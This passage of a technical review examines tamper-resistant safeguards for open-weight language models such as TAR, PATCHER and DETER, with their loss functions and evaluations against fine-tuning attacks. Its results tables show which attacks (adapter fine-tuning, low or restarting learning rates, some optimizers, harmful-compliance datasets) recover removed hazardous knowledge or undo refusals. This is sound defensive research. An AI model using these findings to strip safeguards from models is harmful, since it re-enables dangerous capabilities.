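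That choice looks questionable on these averages alone. Setting $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ gives nearly all the resistance and lowers MMLU by 4.8 points instead of 12.6. The argument for the higher setting would have to be that it blocks some attacks the lower one lets through, since an attacker needs only one that works. The paper doesn't report results for individual attacks at the lower setting, so that remains a guess.

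Tamirisa and colleagues also trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps with held-out biology text. The attacker's loss always plateaued before dropping, and longer simulated attacks produced higher and longer plateaus. Henderson and colleagues had seen the same tendency with MLAC. In a separate 1,000-step attack on the model trained against 64-step attacks, the loss never fell below 7, while the same attack on the LLMU model brought the loss down to ordinary levels in under 20 steps. Qi and colleagues later found that the outcome at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this but maintain that the plateau lasts for 500 steps.

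The TAR paper has no ablation for two parts of the method. It states that matching activations keeps general ability high but gives no figures for a model trained without this matching. It also doesn't compare the first-order gradient with an exact one, which would have been very hard to compute for a model of this size.

### Training refusals to survive

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses harmful requests, so Tamirisa and colleagues used its existing training as the initial safeguard and skipped Random Mapping. The simulated attacks again lasted 64 steps and trained the model on answers that human raters had judged worse than an alternative.

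Entropy is a poor target in this setting, because a model that responds to harmful requests with random tokens has not refused them. The tamper-resistance loss is the one from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of answers. For a request $x$ with a refusal $y_r$ and a harmful answer $y_h$, it is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_w(y_r\mid x)}{p_0(y_r\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_w(y_h\mid x)}{p_0(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

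where $p_w$ is the probability under the attacked weights, $p_0$ the probability under the original model, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small if the refusal has gained probability compared with the harmful answer, despite the attack. The defender ran 100 rounds instead of 750, with $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 0.1 instead of 4, and finished with 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning to make the model more helpful again.

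Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks using a collection of 541 conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. They then measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, where the attacks are jailbreak prompts. R2D2 is a model trained against automatically generated jailbreaks. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards noise, and representation rerouting pushes them away from their original direction.

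| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | MT-Bench, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| R2D2 | 25.0% | 78.3% | 6.0 |
| RepNoise | 18.8% | 74.5% | 6.2 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

(The paper's prose puts TAR's success rate after the attacks at 61.7%, but both of its tables have 63.9%.)

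This result is much weaker than the one for knowledge. After the attacks, nearly two thirds of harmful requests still succeed on the TAR model, a rate 8.6 points below the ordinary model's. Before the attacks, jailbreaks work on the TAR model 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. The TAR model is also less useful, scoring 1.8 points lower on MT-Bench. R2D2 and RepNoise started from different base models, so only the rows for ordinary training, rerouting and TAR are directly comparable.

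Training seemed to go well. By the last rounds, the model preferred the refusal in nearly every pair, at every point along the simulated attacks. Some of the gap between that and 63.9% may come from the data, since the test attacks used conversations that the model had never trained against. The loss could also contribute, because it compares a refusal with one particular harmful answer, and a model can rank the refusal higher but still produce a different harmful answer when it writes freely. HarmBench also adds jailbreak prompts, which TAR doesn't train against. Tamirisa and colleagues also note that the DPO loss doesn't necessarily flatten the attacker's loss, as the entropy loss does for knowledge restriction.

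"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" states that the success rate before an attack wasn't a priority, and suggests combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard such as representation rerouting. The rerouted model had the lowest success rate before the attacks and the highest after them. The knowledge experiments don't rule out this combination, since Random Mapping was also weak against fine-tuning but kept its pre-attack effect when the defender added the second phase.

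## Which loss the defender optimizes after the simulated attack

After each simulated attack, the defender needs a loss that measures how well the attack worked. Henderson and colleagues used the obvious choice in MLAC, the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this loss worked poorly on a language model, and they list their choice of a different one among the crucial factors behind TAR's results.

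### The candidates

Let $p_v$ be the probability that the attacked model gives to token $v$, $p_y$ its probability for the actual next token, and $\lvert V\rvert$ the vocabulary size. The table gives each loss for one token, except in the last row, where the loss is for one pair of answers. The defender minimizes the average loss over a batch and over several points along the simulated attack.

| Loss | Formula | Used in | Lowest when |
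|---|---|---|---|
| Negated cross-entropy | $\log p_y$ | MLAC | the correct token has zero probability |
| Clamped negated cross-entropy | $\max(\log p_y,\,-\log\lvert V\rvert)$ | MLAC-AR | the correct token is no likelier than under uniform guessing |
| Inverse cross-entropy | $-\log(1-p_y)$ | *SOPHON*, SOPHON-AR | the correct token has zero probability |
| Distance from uniform | $-\frac{1}{\lvert V\rvert}\sum_v \log(\lvert V\rvert\, p_v)$ | *SOPHON* | all tokens are equally likely |
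| Negative entropy | $\sum_v p_v \log p_v$ | TAR, for knowledge | all tokens are equally likely |
| Preference loss (DPO) | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_r-\Delta_h)\big)$ | TAR, for refusals | the refusal has gained far more than the harmful answer |

In the last row, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_h$ are the changes in the log-probability of the refusal and of the harmful answer, relative to the original model.

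The three cross-entropy losses depend only on the probability the model gives the correct token. A model can satisfy them by putting nearly all its probability on a wrong token, which is the flipped-answer problem that MLAC's calibration step was meant to prevent. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, regardless of which token is correct. Maximum entropy is a stricter requirement than high cross-entropy. If a Llama 3 model's predictions are exactly uniform, the attacker's cross-entropy is 11.76 on any text, but a model can also reach 11.76 or more while putting almost all its probability on a wrong token.

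*SOPHON* had already proposed a loss that, like TAR's, pushes the model's predictions toward the uniform distribution. Both losses measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, but in opposite directions. *SOPHON*'s loss goes to infinity as any token's probability goes to zero, whereas TAR's negative entropy loss stays between $-\log\lvert V\rvert$ and 0.

### Why reversing the attacker's loss fails

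Negated cross-entropy has no lower limit, so a defender can always reduce it by making the correct token less likely, even long after the model has become useless on the forbidden subject. The average loss also doesn't show how the damage is distributed across tokens, because one token with a loss of 1,176 adds as much to it as a hundred tokens with a loss of 11.76 each.

A single large loss can also dominate the average along the simulated attack. Suppose the defender measures the attacker's loss at 16 points. A loss of 160 at the first point and 1 at the other fifteen averages 10.9, while a loss of 10 at every point averages 10. The first pattern scores higher on the defender's objective, but an attacker who keeps fine-tuning past the first point ends up with a working model.

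Tamirisa and colleagues found that the defended model learned to make the attacker's loss explode at the start of the simulated attack while the later losses stayed low. Some of their runs also diverged, which led them to cap the loss.

Tamirisa and colleagues plot the loss along the 64 simulated steps at several stages of the 750 rounds of training. With clamped negated cross-entropy, the defense affected only the start of the attack (the first few steps according to the main text, only the first according to the appendix), and the attack then quickly recovered. With negative entropy, the predictions eventually came close to uniform at all 64 steps. They describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value instead of just raising its starting point.

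These plots are weaker evidence than they look, because Tamirisa and colleagues smoothed the curves and because one plot tracks cross-entropy while the other tracks entropy. They show whether each defender achieved its own objective, but not which model a real attacker would find harder to fine-tune.

The missing bound also can't be the whole explanation, because the run in the plot had a bound. With the loss clamped at 11.76, the defender gained nothing from raising the first-step loss above that value, yet the defense still failed at later steps.

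### A vocabulary of four tokens

A toy example illustrates another possible explanation. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the first is correct. One model is confidently wrong, predicting (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01). Another assigns each token a probability of 0.25.

| Predictions | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Length of the attacker's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) | 4.61 | 0.17 | 1.39 |
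| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.87 |

The gradient here is with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For cross-entropy, it equals the predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. (The gradient length of 1.39 in the first row matches the loss of 1.39 in the second only by coincidence.)

A defender who judges by cross-entropy would prefer a confidently wrong model to one with uniform predictions, since its loss is more than three times as high (4.61 versus 1.39). But the confidently wrong model also gives the attacker a larger gradient to follow, and the attacker can remove 70% of its loss by making its predictions uniform, without teaching it anything about the subject. For Llama, the part of the loss above 11.76 can be removed the same way.

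This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a uniform target is better. Suppose the attacker could change the four logits directly by gradient descent, with a step size of 1. In four steps, the confidently wrong model's loss falls from 4.61 to 2.73, 1.25, 0.53 and 0.30, while the uniform model's falls from 1.39 to 0.74, 0.44, 0.29 and 0.22. The gap between them shrinks from 3.22 to 0.08, but the uniform model's loss is lower at every step, so it is always easier to attack.

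A real attacker changes the logits by changing the weights, so the difficulty of an attack depends on how the logits respond to the weights. That response can differ enormously between two models with identical predictions. The size of the gradient may not matter much, because optimizers such as Adam rescale their steps. Any resistance TAR has must therefore come from the weights that training finds while raising entropy, and it can't be measured from the predictions alone.

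The example is more informative about the defender's side. The next table gives the length of the defender's gradient under each loss, again with respect to the logits, in three situations. In the first, the attack has succeeded and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.97.

| Defender's loss | Attack has succeeded | Confidently wrong | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated cross-entropy | 0.03 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
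| Inverse cross-entropy | 1.12 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Negative entropy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The gradient of negated cross-entropy is 40 times larger where the attacker is failing badly than where the attacker has succeeded. When the defender sums gradients along a simulated attack, the early steps, where the model is still wrong, can outweigh the later ones, which would produce the pattern in the plots. Clamping the loss sets the gradient to zero above the cap, but below the cap the gradient still grows as the attacker does worse.

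With the two uniform-target losses, the gradient shrinks as the predictions approach uniform, so once the defender has dealt with the early steps, the remaining gradient comes from the later ones. Negative entropy has a weak gradient when the model is very confident, but a larger one when it is less certain, with a norm of 0.47 for the prediction (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Language models are uncertain about most words, so this weakness may not matter much.

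This reasoning is weaker evidence than an experiment. By the same reasoning, inverse cross-entropy should do very well, since it pushes hardest where the attack has succeeded, but on a language model it did worst.

TAR's entropy target carries over to longer attacks to some extent. In a 1,000-step attack on the biology model, the entropy of the predictions stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, roughly three times the length of the simulated attacks.

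### The loss for refusals

The preference loss depends only on the difference between $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_h$, the changes in the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer relative to the original model. Suppose that after the attack the refusal is about 150 times less likely ($\Delta_r = -5$) and the harmful answer is about 500 million times less likely ($\Delta_h = -20$). With $\beta = 1$, the loss is practically zero, although the model has become much less likely to write the refusal and could write nonsense instead.

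Like the uniform-target losses, the preference loss can't diverge as negated cross-entropy does, because its gradient fades once the margin is large. But Tamirisa and colleagues don't report training a refusal model against simulated attacks with any other loss, so the modest result for refusals could be due to the loss, the shorter training or refusal being harder to protect.

### MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR

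The baselines that Tamirisa and colleagues built come closest to a direct comparison of the losses. MLAC-AR uses the clamped version of the reversed loss. SOPHON-AR uses inverse cross-entropy and alternates between suppression and repair, as *SOPHON* does. For each loss, they also tested a method that applies a similar objective directly to the released weights, without simulating an attack. Min Posterior uses inverse cross-entropy, like SOPHON-AR, but ignores tokens whose probability is below 1/128,256. LLMU is a looser match for MLAC-AR.

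These are the biology results, with the undefended model at 67.3% on MMLU and 70.5% on WMDP.

| Type of loss | Simulated attacks | MMLU, before attack | WMDP, before attack | WMDP, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise cross-entropy | No (LLMU) | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| | Yes (MLAC-AR) | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| Inverse cross-entropy | No (Min Posterior) | 65.6% | 50.4% | 66.0% |
| | Yes (SOPHON-AR) | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
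| Maximize entropy | No (Max Entropy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 65.8% |
| | Yes (TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Without simulated attacks, an attacker recovers to above 60% accuracy whichever loss the defender uses. With them, entropy lowers post-attack accuracy by 31 points and MMLU by 10, while MLAC-AR lowers post-attack accuracy by only 11 points and MMLU by 16. SOPHON-AR is close to guessing on every measure, and Tamirisa and colleagues call it unusable. Inverse cross-entropy doesn't cause this damage by itself, since Min Posterior uses it without simulated attacks and kept nearly all of its general knowledge, so the failure came from something about combining it with simulated attacks on a language model.

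MLAC-AR held up better in chemistry, where the attacks raised accuracy by less than four points on average.

This table doesn't settle which loss is better. Tamirisa and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and they wrote and tuned both adaptations themselves. They describe the tuning as extensive, and there is no sign of bad faith, but people usually know their own method best and can tell when it isn't working properly. Parts of TAR other than its loss could also account for some of the gap. Tamirisa and colleagues describe MLAC-AR's reversed loss and clamp but don't say whether the model started from Random Mapping, as TAR does.

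They also adapted only one of the two classification losses in *SOPHON*. The one they left out, distance from uniform, is the natural alternative to negative entropy because both have the same target. In the four-token example, its gradient is more than five times as large when the attack has succeeded. Running TAR with that loss and nothing else changed would be informative, and fairly easy for anyone who can already run TAR.

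### Later comparisons and replacements

Defenses since TAR use different objectives. Some, such as the one in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, drop the post-attack loss altogether, and others have gone back to negated cross-entropy.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried several losses with a simulated attacker on models of 14 million to about one billion weights. For each method, they ran an automated search over settings with hundreds of trials, each ending with the same amount of relearning, and discarded trials that did too much damage to general ability. Negated cross-entropy did best in one group of experiments, which tried to remove the ability to write Python and molecular biology knowledge and scored each method by its loss on the forget set after relearning. Negative entropy did best in another group, which scored accuracy on WMDP's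 biology questions.

Which loss wins in each case may depend partly on the metric. Training with negated cross-entropy directly raises forget-set loss, so a confidently wrong model scores very well on that metric. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which of four options the model ranks highest. The accuracy result, which agrees with TAR, is more relevant for a developer worried about what an attacker can get the model to answer.

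Sondej and colleagues also changed how the defender uses the gradient, which could explain why negated cross-entropy was usable. They rescale the unlearning gradient to a fixed length before each update, so a diverging loss can't produce ever larger steps. They also discard the update for any weight where it would work against the retain loss, which they call disruption masking. This masking accounted for most of their method's advantage over TAR. However, they compared against a simplified TAR, without the initial safeguard and with the two loops merged into one, so the comparison doesn't show how the full method would have performed. Still, it suggests that the choice of loss could matter less than TAR's experiments imply, if the defender controls the damage in some other way.

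In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used negated cross-entropy with no simulated attack and no clamp. They trained models of up to about one billion weights from scratch on text with medical documents filtered out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring the model's medical loss down to that of a model trained on unfiltered text.

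| Model size | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million weights | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million weights | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and the loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than for a model trained on everything. So the loss that diverged in TAR's outer loop worked well here. One difference is that the 50 ordinary steps after each suppression step can repair collateral damage before it builds up. Another is that there is no simulated attack, so the defender can't concentrate on its early steps at the expense of later ones.

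The absolute numbers are less impressive, since 2.09 million tokens is around 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the largest model saw in pre-training. Only developers who control pre-training can use the method, and it was tested here on medical text and small models. The results can't be compared directly with TAR's, which are test accuracies for an existing model with eight billion weights.

Whether the defender should raise or lower entropy may also depend on how the attacker trains. *Token Buncher* (2025) defends against attackers who use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. It minimizes the entropy of the model's responses to harmful requests, the opposite of what TAR does for knowledge restriction. The idea is that reinforcement learning needs varied answers to choose between, and a model that always gives the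 same refusal leaves nothing better to reinforce. *Token Buncher* also has a second objective, which adds noise among the unlikely tokens. The defender spends the first eighth of training on low entropy alone and then alternates between the two objectives, to avoid balancing them in a weighted sum.

TAR's loss is designed to counter an attacker who trains on a fixed set of texts. High entropy gives that attacker no head start, but it would give an attacker using reinforcement learning varied outputs to learn from, although most would be gibberish. Experiments on a model trained with TAR would be needed to show whether that variety helps in practice.

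## Which attacks TAR simulated, and which others it resisted

Whatever loss the defender chooses, training can only optimize against the attacks it simulates. TAR simulated a few similar attacks and was tested against attacks that differed from them in many ways. Comparing the two sets shows how far its resistance extended beyond the simulated attacks.

### The simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attacks for each subject, one for each combination of three kinds of training text and two learning rates. The attacks were otherwise the same, each using AdamW (a common version of the Adam optimizer) for 64 steps and updating all of the model's weights.

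In biology, the attacks used text from one of the forget set's two sources, or a mixture that began with harmless retain-set text and switched to forget-set text at a random point. Chemistry and cybersecurity each had a single source of forget-set text, so the attacks there used forget-set text, retain-set text or a mixture of the two.

An attack can work even if it trains the model only on harmless text. RMU, the unlearning method that TAR was compared with, had lowered biology accuracy to 31.2%, but two such attacks raised it to 60% and 68%. The knowledge was still in the RMU model, and ordinary training was enough to undo whatever blocked it.

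If the defender draws the six attacks equally often, each appears in about 125 of the 750 rounds. For refusals, the set had only three attacks, which used the same dataset and differed only in learning rate.

### Results by class of attack

The biology model underwent 26 test attacks of 500 steps each. The table groups them by how they differed from the simulated ones. It gives post-attack accuracy for TAR and, as a check on the attacks, for RMU. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, and the undefended model scores 70.5%.

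| Class of attack | Simulated in training? | Number | TAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forget text, same settings | Yes, but shorter | 2 | 25% | 57–65% |
| Harmless text only | No | 2 | 24% | 60–68% |
| Forget text from a new source | No | 2 | 24% | 70–71% |
| Harmless and forget text mixed | Yes, in a different order | 2 | 28–30% | 54–66% |
| Different batch size | No | 4 | 24–28% | 55–65% |
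| Learning rate that warms up to the trained level | No | 2 | 25% | 60–62% |
| Two other optimizers | No | 4 | 24–28% | 64–70% |
| A third optimizer | No | 2 | 43–44% | 58–68% |
| Learning rate that repeatedly restarts | No | 2 | 52–53% | 64–65% |
| Learning rate below the trained range | No | 2 | 60–61% | 66–67% |
| Adapter-based fine-tuning | No | 2 | 62–68% | 69–70% |

In 18 of the 26 attacks, TAR's accuracy stayed at 30% or below, averaging about 25%, which is what guessing would give. These were not weak attacks, since the same 18 brought RMU's accuracy to at least 54%. Fourteen of them came from classes that TAR had never simulated, which changed the text, batch size, schedule or optimizer. TAR therefore generalized further than one might expect from training on six near-identical attacks.

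The other eight attacks ended between 43% and 68%, with an average of about 55%. TAR's overall average of 35.2% describes no single attack well, since none ended between 30% and 43%. An attacker who picked two of these 26 attacks at random would have a 53% chance of picking at least one of the eight. Real attackers don't choose at random from this list, and one who reads the paper could go straight to the attacks that worked.

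The learning-rate result is the most surprising of the four weaknesses. TAR withstood attacks with larger steps but failed against attacks with smaller ones, even though an attack of the same length moves the weights less far at a lower learning rate. Its resistance therefore can't depend only on how far the attacker gets from the released weights. TAR may have found weights from which steps of the size used in training keep landing where the loss is high, while smaller steps follow the slope down more closely. No published experiment has tested this explanation on the TAR models.

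The restarting schedule may expose the same weakness. It lets the learning rate decay and then resets it to its starting value, so part of the attack runs below the range used in TAR's training. The warm-up schedule also passes through low learning rates, but only briefly at the start, and TAR resisted it.

Adapter attacks were the most successful. An adapter is a small set of new weights that the attacker adds to the model and trains while the original weights stay frozen. This takes much less memory than updating eight billion weights, so many people who fine-tune at home use it. All of TAR's simulated attacks updated the full set of weights. The more successful of the two adapter attacks brought biology accuracy to 68%, within three points of the undefended model.

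The optimizer result is less clear-cut because TAR resisted two optimizers it wasn't trained against but only partly resisted a third. Momentum was one of the two it resisted. Momentum had also failed against *SOPHON*, and small gradients may explain both failures.

### Chemistry and cybersecurity

TAR did better in chemistry and cybersecurity, where the strongest of the 24 attacks reached 38% and 36%, compared with 68% in biology. However, there was less knowledge to recover in these two subjects. The strongest attacks still recovered 57% of the undefended model's margin over guessing in chemistry and 51% in cybersecurity.

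Only adapter attacks had some success in all three subjects, with 32% and 38% in chemistry and 34% and 36% in cybersecurity. Low learning rates worked well in biology but did almost nothing in the other two subjects (25% to 30%). The restarting schedule worked a little in cybersecurity but not in chemistry. Tamirisa and colleagues don't explain these differences. Several explanations are possible because the three models were trained with different forget sets and simulated attacks.

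The TAR paper summarizes post-attack accuracy as near random chance for nearly all attacks. Across the three subjects, 56 of the 74 attacks (about three quarters) ended at 30% or below. Elsewhere the paper gives a more careful account, reporting that TAR's robustness varies for adapters and for some learning rates outside the trained range. It describes this as a sign that TAR is sensitive to which attacks are sampled during training.

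### Repairing one gap

One ingredient of the six biology attacks, the mixture of harmless and forbidden text, was added later. Earlier versions of TAR had not simulated it, and an attack that used such a mixture broke them. To measure how much the addition helped, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a biology model without it and ran the same 26 attacks on it.

| Simulated attacks | Two mixed-text attacks | All 26 attacks |
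|---|---|---|
| Without the mixture | 58.7% | 44.9% |
| With the mixture | 29.7% | 35.2% |

Accuracy after the two mixed-text attacks fell by 29 points, almost to the level of guessing. Average accuracy after the other 24 attacks also fell, from about 44% to about 36%, so adding one kind of attack to the training set improved resistance to other kinds too. The published averages don't show whether TAR now resists some attacks that used to succeed or whether its remaining weaknesses used to be worse.

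Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that developers can patch specific vulnerabilities, and expect that future work could easily close the remaining gaps. The test attacks were nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones and, according to the appendix, used the texts in the opposite order, with the forbidden text first. This favors their view, because the model had evidently learned something more general than how to resist one particular sequence of training steps.

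But the experiment may also show how much the defense depends on its training set. The model without the patch had already trained against the forbidden text and had seen the harmless text through its retain loss, yet an attacker who merely combined the two got 58.7%. The developer would have had no warning of this from the model's behavior against the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues discovered the problem because they happened to try that attack.

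The patch also came before release, whereas someone who finds another gap in a published model can keep using it. So the dependence on the training set is the more important finding for anyone deciding whether to publish a model, though the patch is still encouraging for researchers comparing versions of a method.

The paper closes none of the remaining gaps, which makes it harder to accept that they are easy to close. Simulating adapters is an obvious candidate and should take less memory than the attacks TAR already simulates, but the paper reports no results from such a run. It also doesn't give the unpatched model's general-knowledge score, so we can't tell whether the patch contributed to TAR's 12.6-point drop on MMLU. If every patch lowers general knowledge a little, a developer can apply only a limited number.

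A more systematic experiment would leave out each class of attack in turn, train on the rest and test on the missing one, to measure how far resistance spreads from one class to another. The biology results partly answer this for a training set of six attacks, where resistance spread easily to new batch sizes and new text but hardly at all to adapters.

### How long the simulated attack should be

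Length is the only property of the simulated attack that Tamirisa and colleagues varied on its own. As they increased it from 8 steps to 64, the loss plateaus became higher and longer.

When TAR simulated 64 steps of fine-tuning, the plateau held for 500 steps of a real attack, nearly eight times as many. In one 1,000-step attack, the predictions became less uniform after about 200 steps but the loss did not fall any further, so the model was becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. The loss never went below 7, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,100.

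Ordinary meta-learning aims for good results after as few steps as possible, whereas a defender has a reason to simulate as many steps as is practical. Tamirisa and colleagues call this a beneficial tradeoff, since a developer can use more compute to get more robustness. They chose 64 steps as a compromise with training time.

However, the experiment tested all four models against only one type of attack, full fine-tuning on forbidden text, which TAR already resists at 500 steps. It doesn't show that longer simulations would help against attacks that use adapters or low learning rates. The published curves track the attacker's loss instead of accuracy on test questions. Four simulation lengths are also too few to show how the plateau grows. If it stayed at eight times the simulated length, a developer who feared attacks of 5,000 steps would have to simulate about 640 steps per round, ten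 times as many as TAR did.

Researchers at Tsinghua University, Georgia Tech and two other institutes took up the question of length in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). They analyze the first-order gradient under the assumption that the simulated and the real attack use the same data and learning rate and differ only in length. Let $\sigma$ be the error in the defender's gradient, divided by the size of the correct gradient. They show that

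$$\sigma \;\le\; \eta\,\big(M_{\text{att}}\,k_{\text{real}} + M_{\text{def}}\,G\,(k_{\text{real}} - k_{\text{sim}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $k_{\text{sim}}$ and $k_{\text{real}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, with $k_{\text{sim}} \le k_{\text{real}}$. $M_{\text{att}}$ and $M_{\text{def}}$ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change as the weights move. $G$ limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. The last symbol stands for terms that are negligible when the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough.

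The second term shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer and disappears when it is as long as the real one. The first term doesn't depend on $k_{\text{sim}}$. It comes from the first-order approximation, which leaves out the attacker's Hessians. As an invented example, suppose $\eta M$ is 0.001 for both losses, $G$ is 1 and the real attack lasts 500 steps. Simulating all 500 steps instead of 64 lowers the bound from 0.94 to 0.50.

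The bound is also not useful for long attacks on sharply curved losses. In the one-weight bowl from the discussion of meta-gradients, the first term alone would be $0.05 \times 64 = 3.2$, and the actual error was about 26. A bound on the error does not measure robustness, so the argument gives a reason to run longer simulations but does not show that they work.

PATCHER protects a model's refusals by running a simulated attack, recording the total change in the weights, and training the model to keep refusing when that change is added to its weights. It reuses each recorded change for many updates to save compute. The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights and a 2,000-step attack that mixed harmful examples with maths problems. PATCHER gave no robust protection when it simulated 50 attack steps. Protection improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, and more slowly beyond that.

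PATCHER's developers suggest that the gains shrink because the real attacker's data differ from the defender's, so the two attacks follow different paths and a longer simulation goes further along the wrong one. Their tests with other data are consistent with this. PATCHER simulated attacks with harmful examples from one public collection, BeaverTails. The table shows how often the attacked model complied with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

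| Source of the real attacker's harmful data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (different examples) | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

Fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO, the collection that also defeated TAR's refusal model, removed most of the protection. PATCHER kept a larger lead on two other sets of requests after the same attack, so the AdvBench figure is the least favorable one. In general, though, protection weakened as the attacker's data became less like the defender's, and a longer simulation cannot fix that.

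### Choosing which attacks to simulate

The defender's objective averages over the simulated attacks, whereas the objective for image classifiers took the worst perturbation in a ball. The equivalent for fine-tuning would be

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\text{attack}\in A}\;L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);\,D_{\text{TR}}\big)$$

together with the retain loss as before. For a short list $A$, this is easy to do in principle. The defender runs every attack on the list and trains against the most successful one, or draws attacks more often if they have recently done well. With TAR's six biology attacks, each round would take about six times as much simulation.

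Training against the worst simulated attack instead of the average probably wouldn't have helped TAR much. The test attacks most like the simulated ones ended at 25% to 30%, so averaging had not led TAR to neglect any of the simulated attacks. The attacks that succeeded were of kinds TAR had not simulated. The choice between average and worst case matters far more in evaluation, where the same model scores 35.2% on average and 68% in the worst case.

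Some defenses do train against a worst case. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort fifteen defenses by the way they represent the attacker. One family uses

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_{c}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model is safe and useful, $L_c$ is low when it is capable, and $\Delta$ is a set of permitted changes to the weights or the activations. This resembles adversarial training for images closely, including the bound on the change, which a fine-tuning attacker has no reason to respect. One member of this family, VAA, also gives extra attention to the group of training examples on which the model is currently doing worst. That is a worst case over the defender's own data, and it doesn't widen the range of attackers.

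The other defenses that Zloczower and colleagues describe as looking ahead explicitly simulate an attack. Several simulate a single harmful gradient step, while MLAC and TAR simulate many. Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defense protects the model only within the region or attack length its objective covers, and that the attacker sees the released weights before choosing how long to train. With all six defenses they tested, the model became more harmful when the attack continued.

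The number of complete attacks to simulate grows quickly as a defender varies more properties. Three options each for the text, optimizer, learning rate and schedule, plus a choice between adapters and full fine-tuning, make 162 combinations, so each would come up fewer than five times on average in 750 rounds. If the defender instead drew each property separately in every round, each optimizer would appear in about 250 rounds and adapters in about 375. This relies on resistance to individual properties carrying over to combinations of them, which would have to be tested. TAR's results suggest that some properties, such as batch size, could be left out.

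Other methods also leave some attacks uncovered, though not the same ones as TAR. According to the PATCHER paper, most earlier defenses of refusals were designed against fine-tuning with adapters, and in its tests they fell short against full fine-tuning. TAR has the opposite weakness, since it holds up less well against adapters. Simulating both kinds of attack would presumably work better than simulating either alone, though the model might lose more of its general ability.

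A defender could search for attacks instead of listing them in advance. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing models against tampering, automatically searches each attack's settings for the most damaging ones. In one experiment, the best adapter attacks reached about 0.63 on StrongREJECT, which scores how fully a model assists with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding two more optimizers to the search produced nothing stronger, but a much larger set of harmful examples raised the score to about 0.7 with a similar loss of general ability. A defender with limited compute might therefore devote more of it to varied data than to varied optimizers.

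That conclusion would be risky for a defended model. The optimizer that got past TAR in biology did no better against RMU than most of the others, so it did not stand out as an especially strong attack, only as one that TAR had not simulated. The search for gaps therefore has to be run on the defended model itself, and repeated after each repair, because a repair can change which attacks work. With images, this search was practical because a few gradient steps on the pixels found a nearly worst-case change. Here, testing each candidate attack takes a whole fine-tuning run, and no gradient leads from one optimizer to another or from full fine-tuning to adapters.

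A learned attacker avoids part of this computation. AntiDote, one of the fifteen defenses in the survey, trains a second network to produce harmful adapters directly while the model trains to withstand them. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, this network can adapt as the defense improves, and it covers adapter attacks, the class that did the most damage to TAR. It also brings back the problem that undermined single-step training for images, because the model may learn to defeat that particular network without becoming harder to fine-tune. The model still doesn't face attackers who train an adapter in the ordinary way or update all the weights.

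## December 2024: An independent re-evaluation and the authors' corrections

TAR's developers chose and ran all of the attacks behind its published scores. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published independent tests of TAR and RepNoise, one of the refusal defenses that TAR's developers had used for comparison. They chose these two because the developers of both had defined their threat models clearly and said when their defenses would fail. The group included Peter Henderson, who had developed MLAC, and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break image defenses using adaptive attacks.

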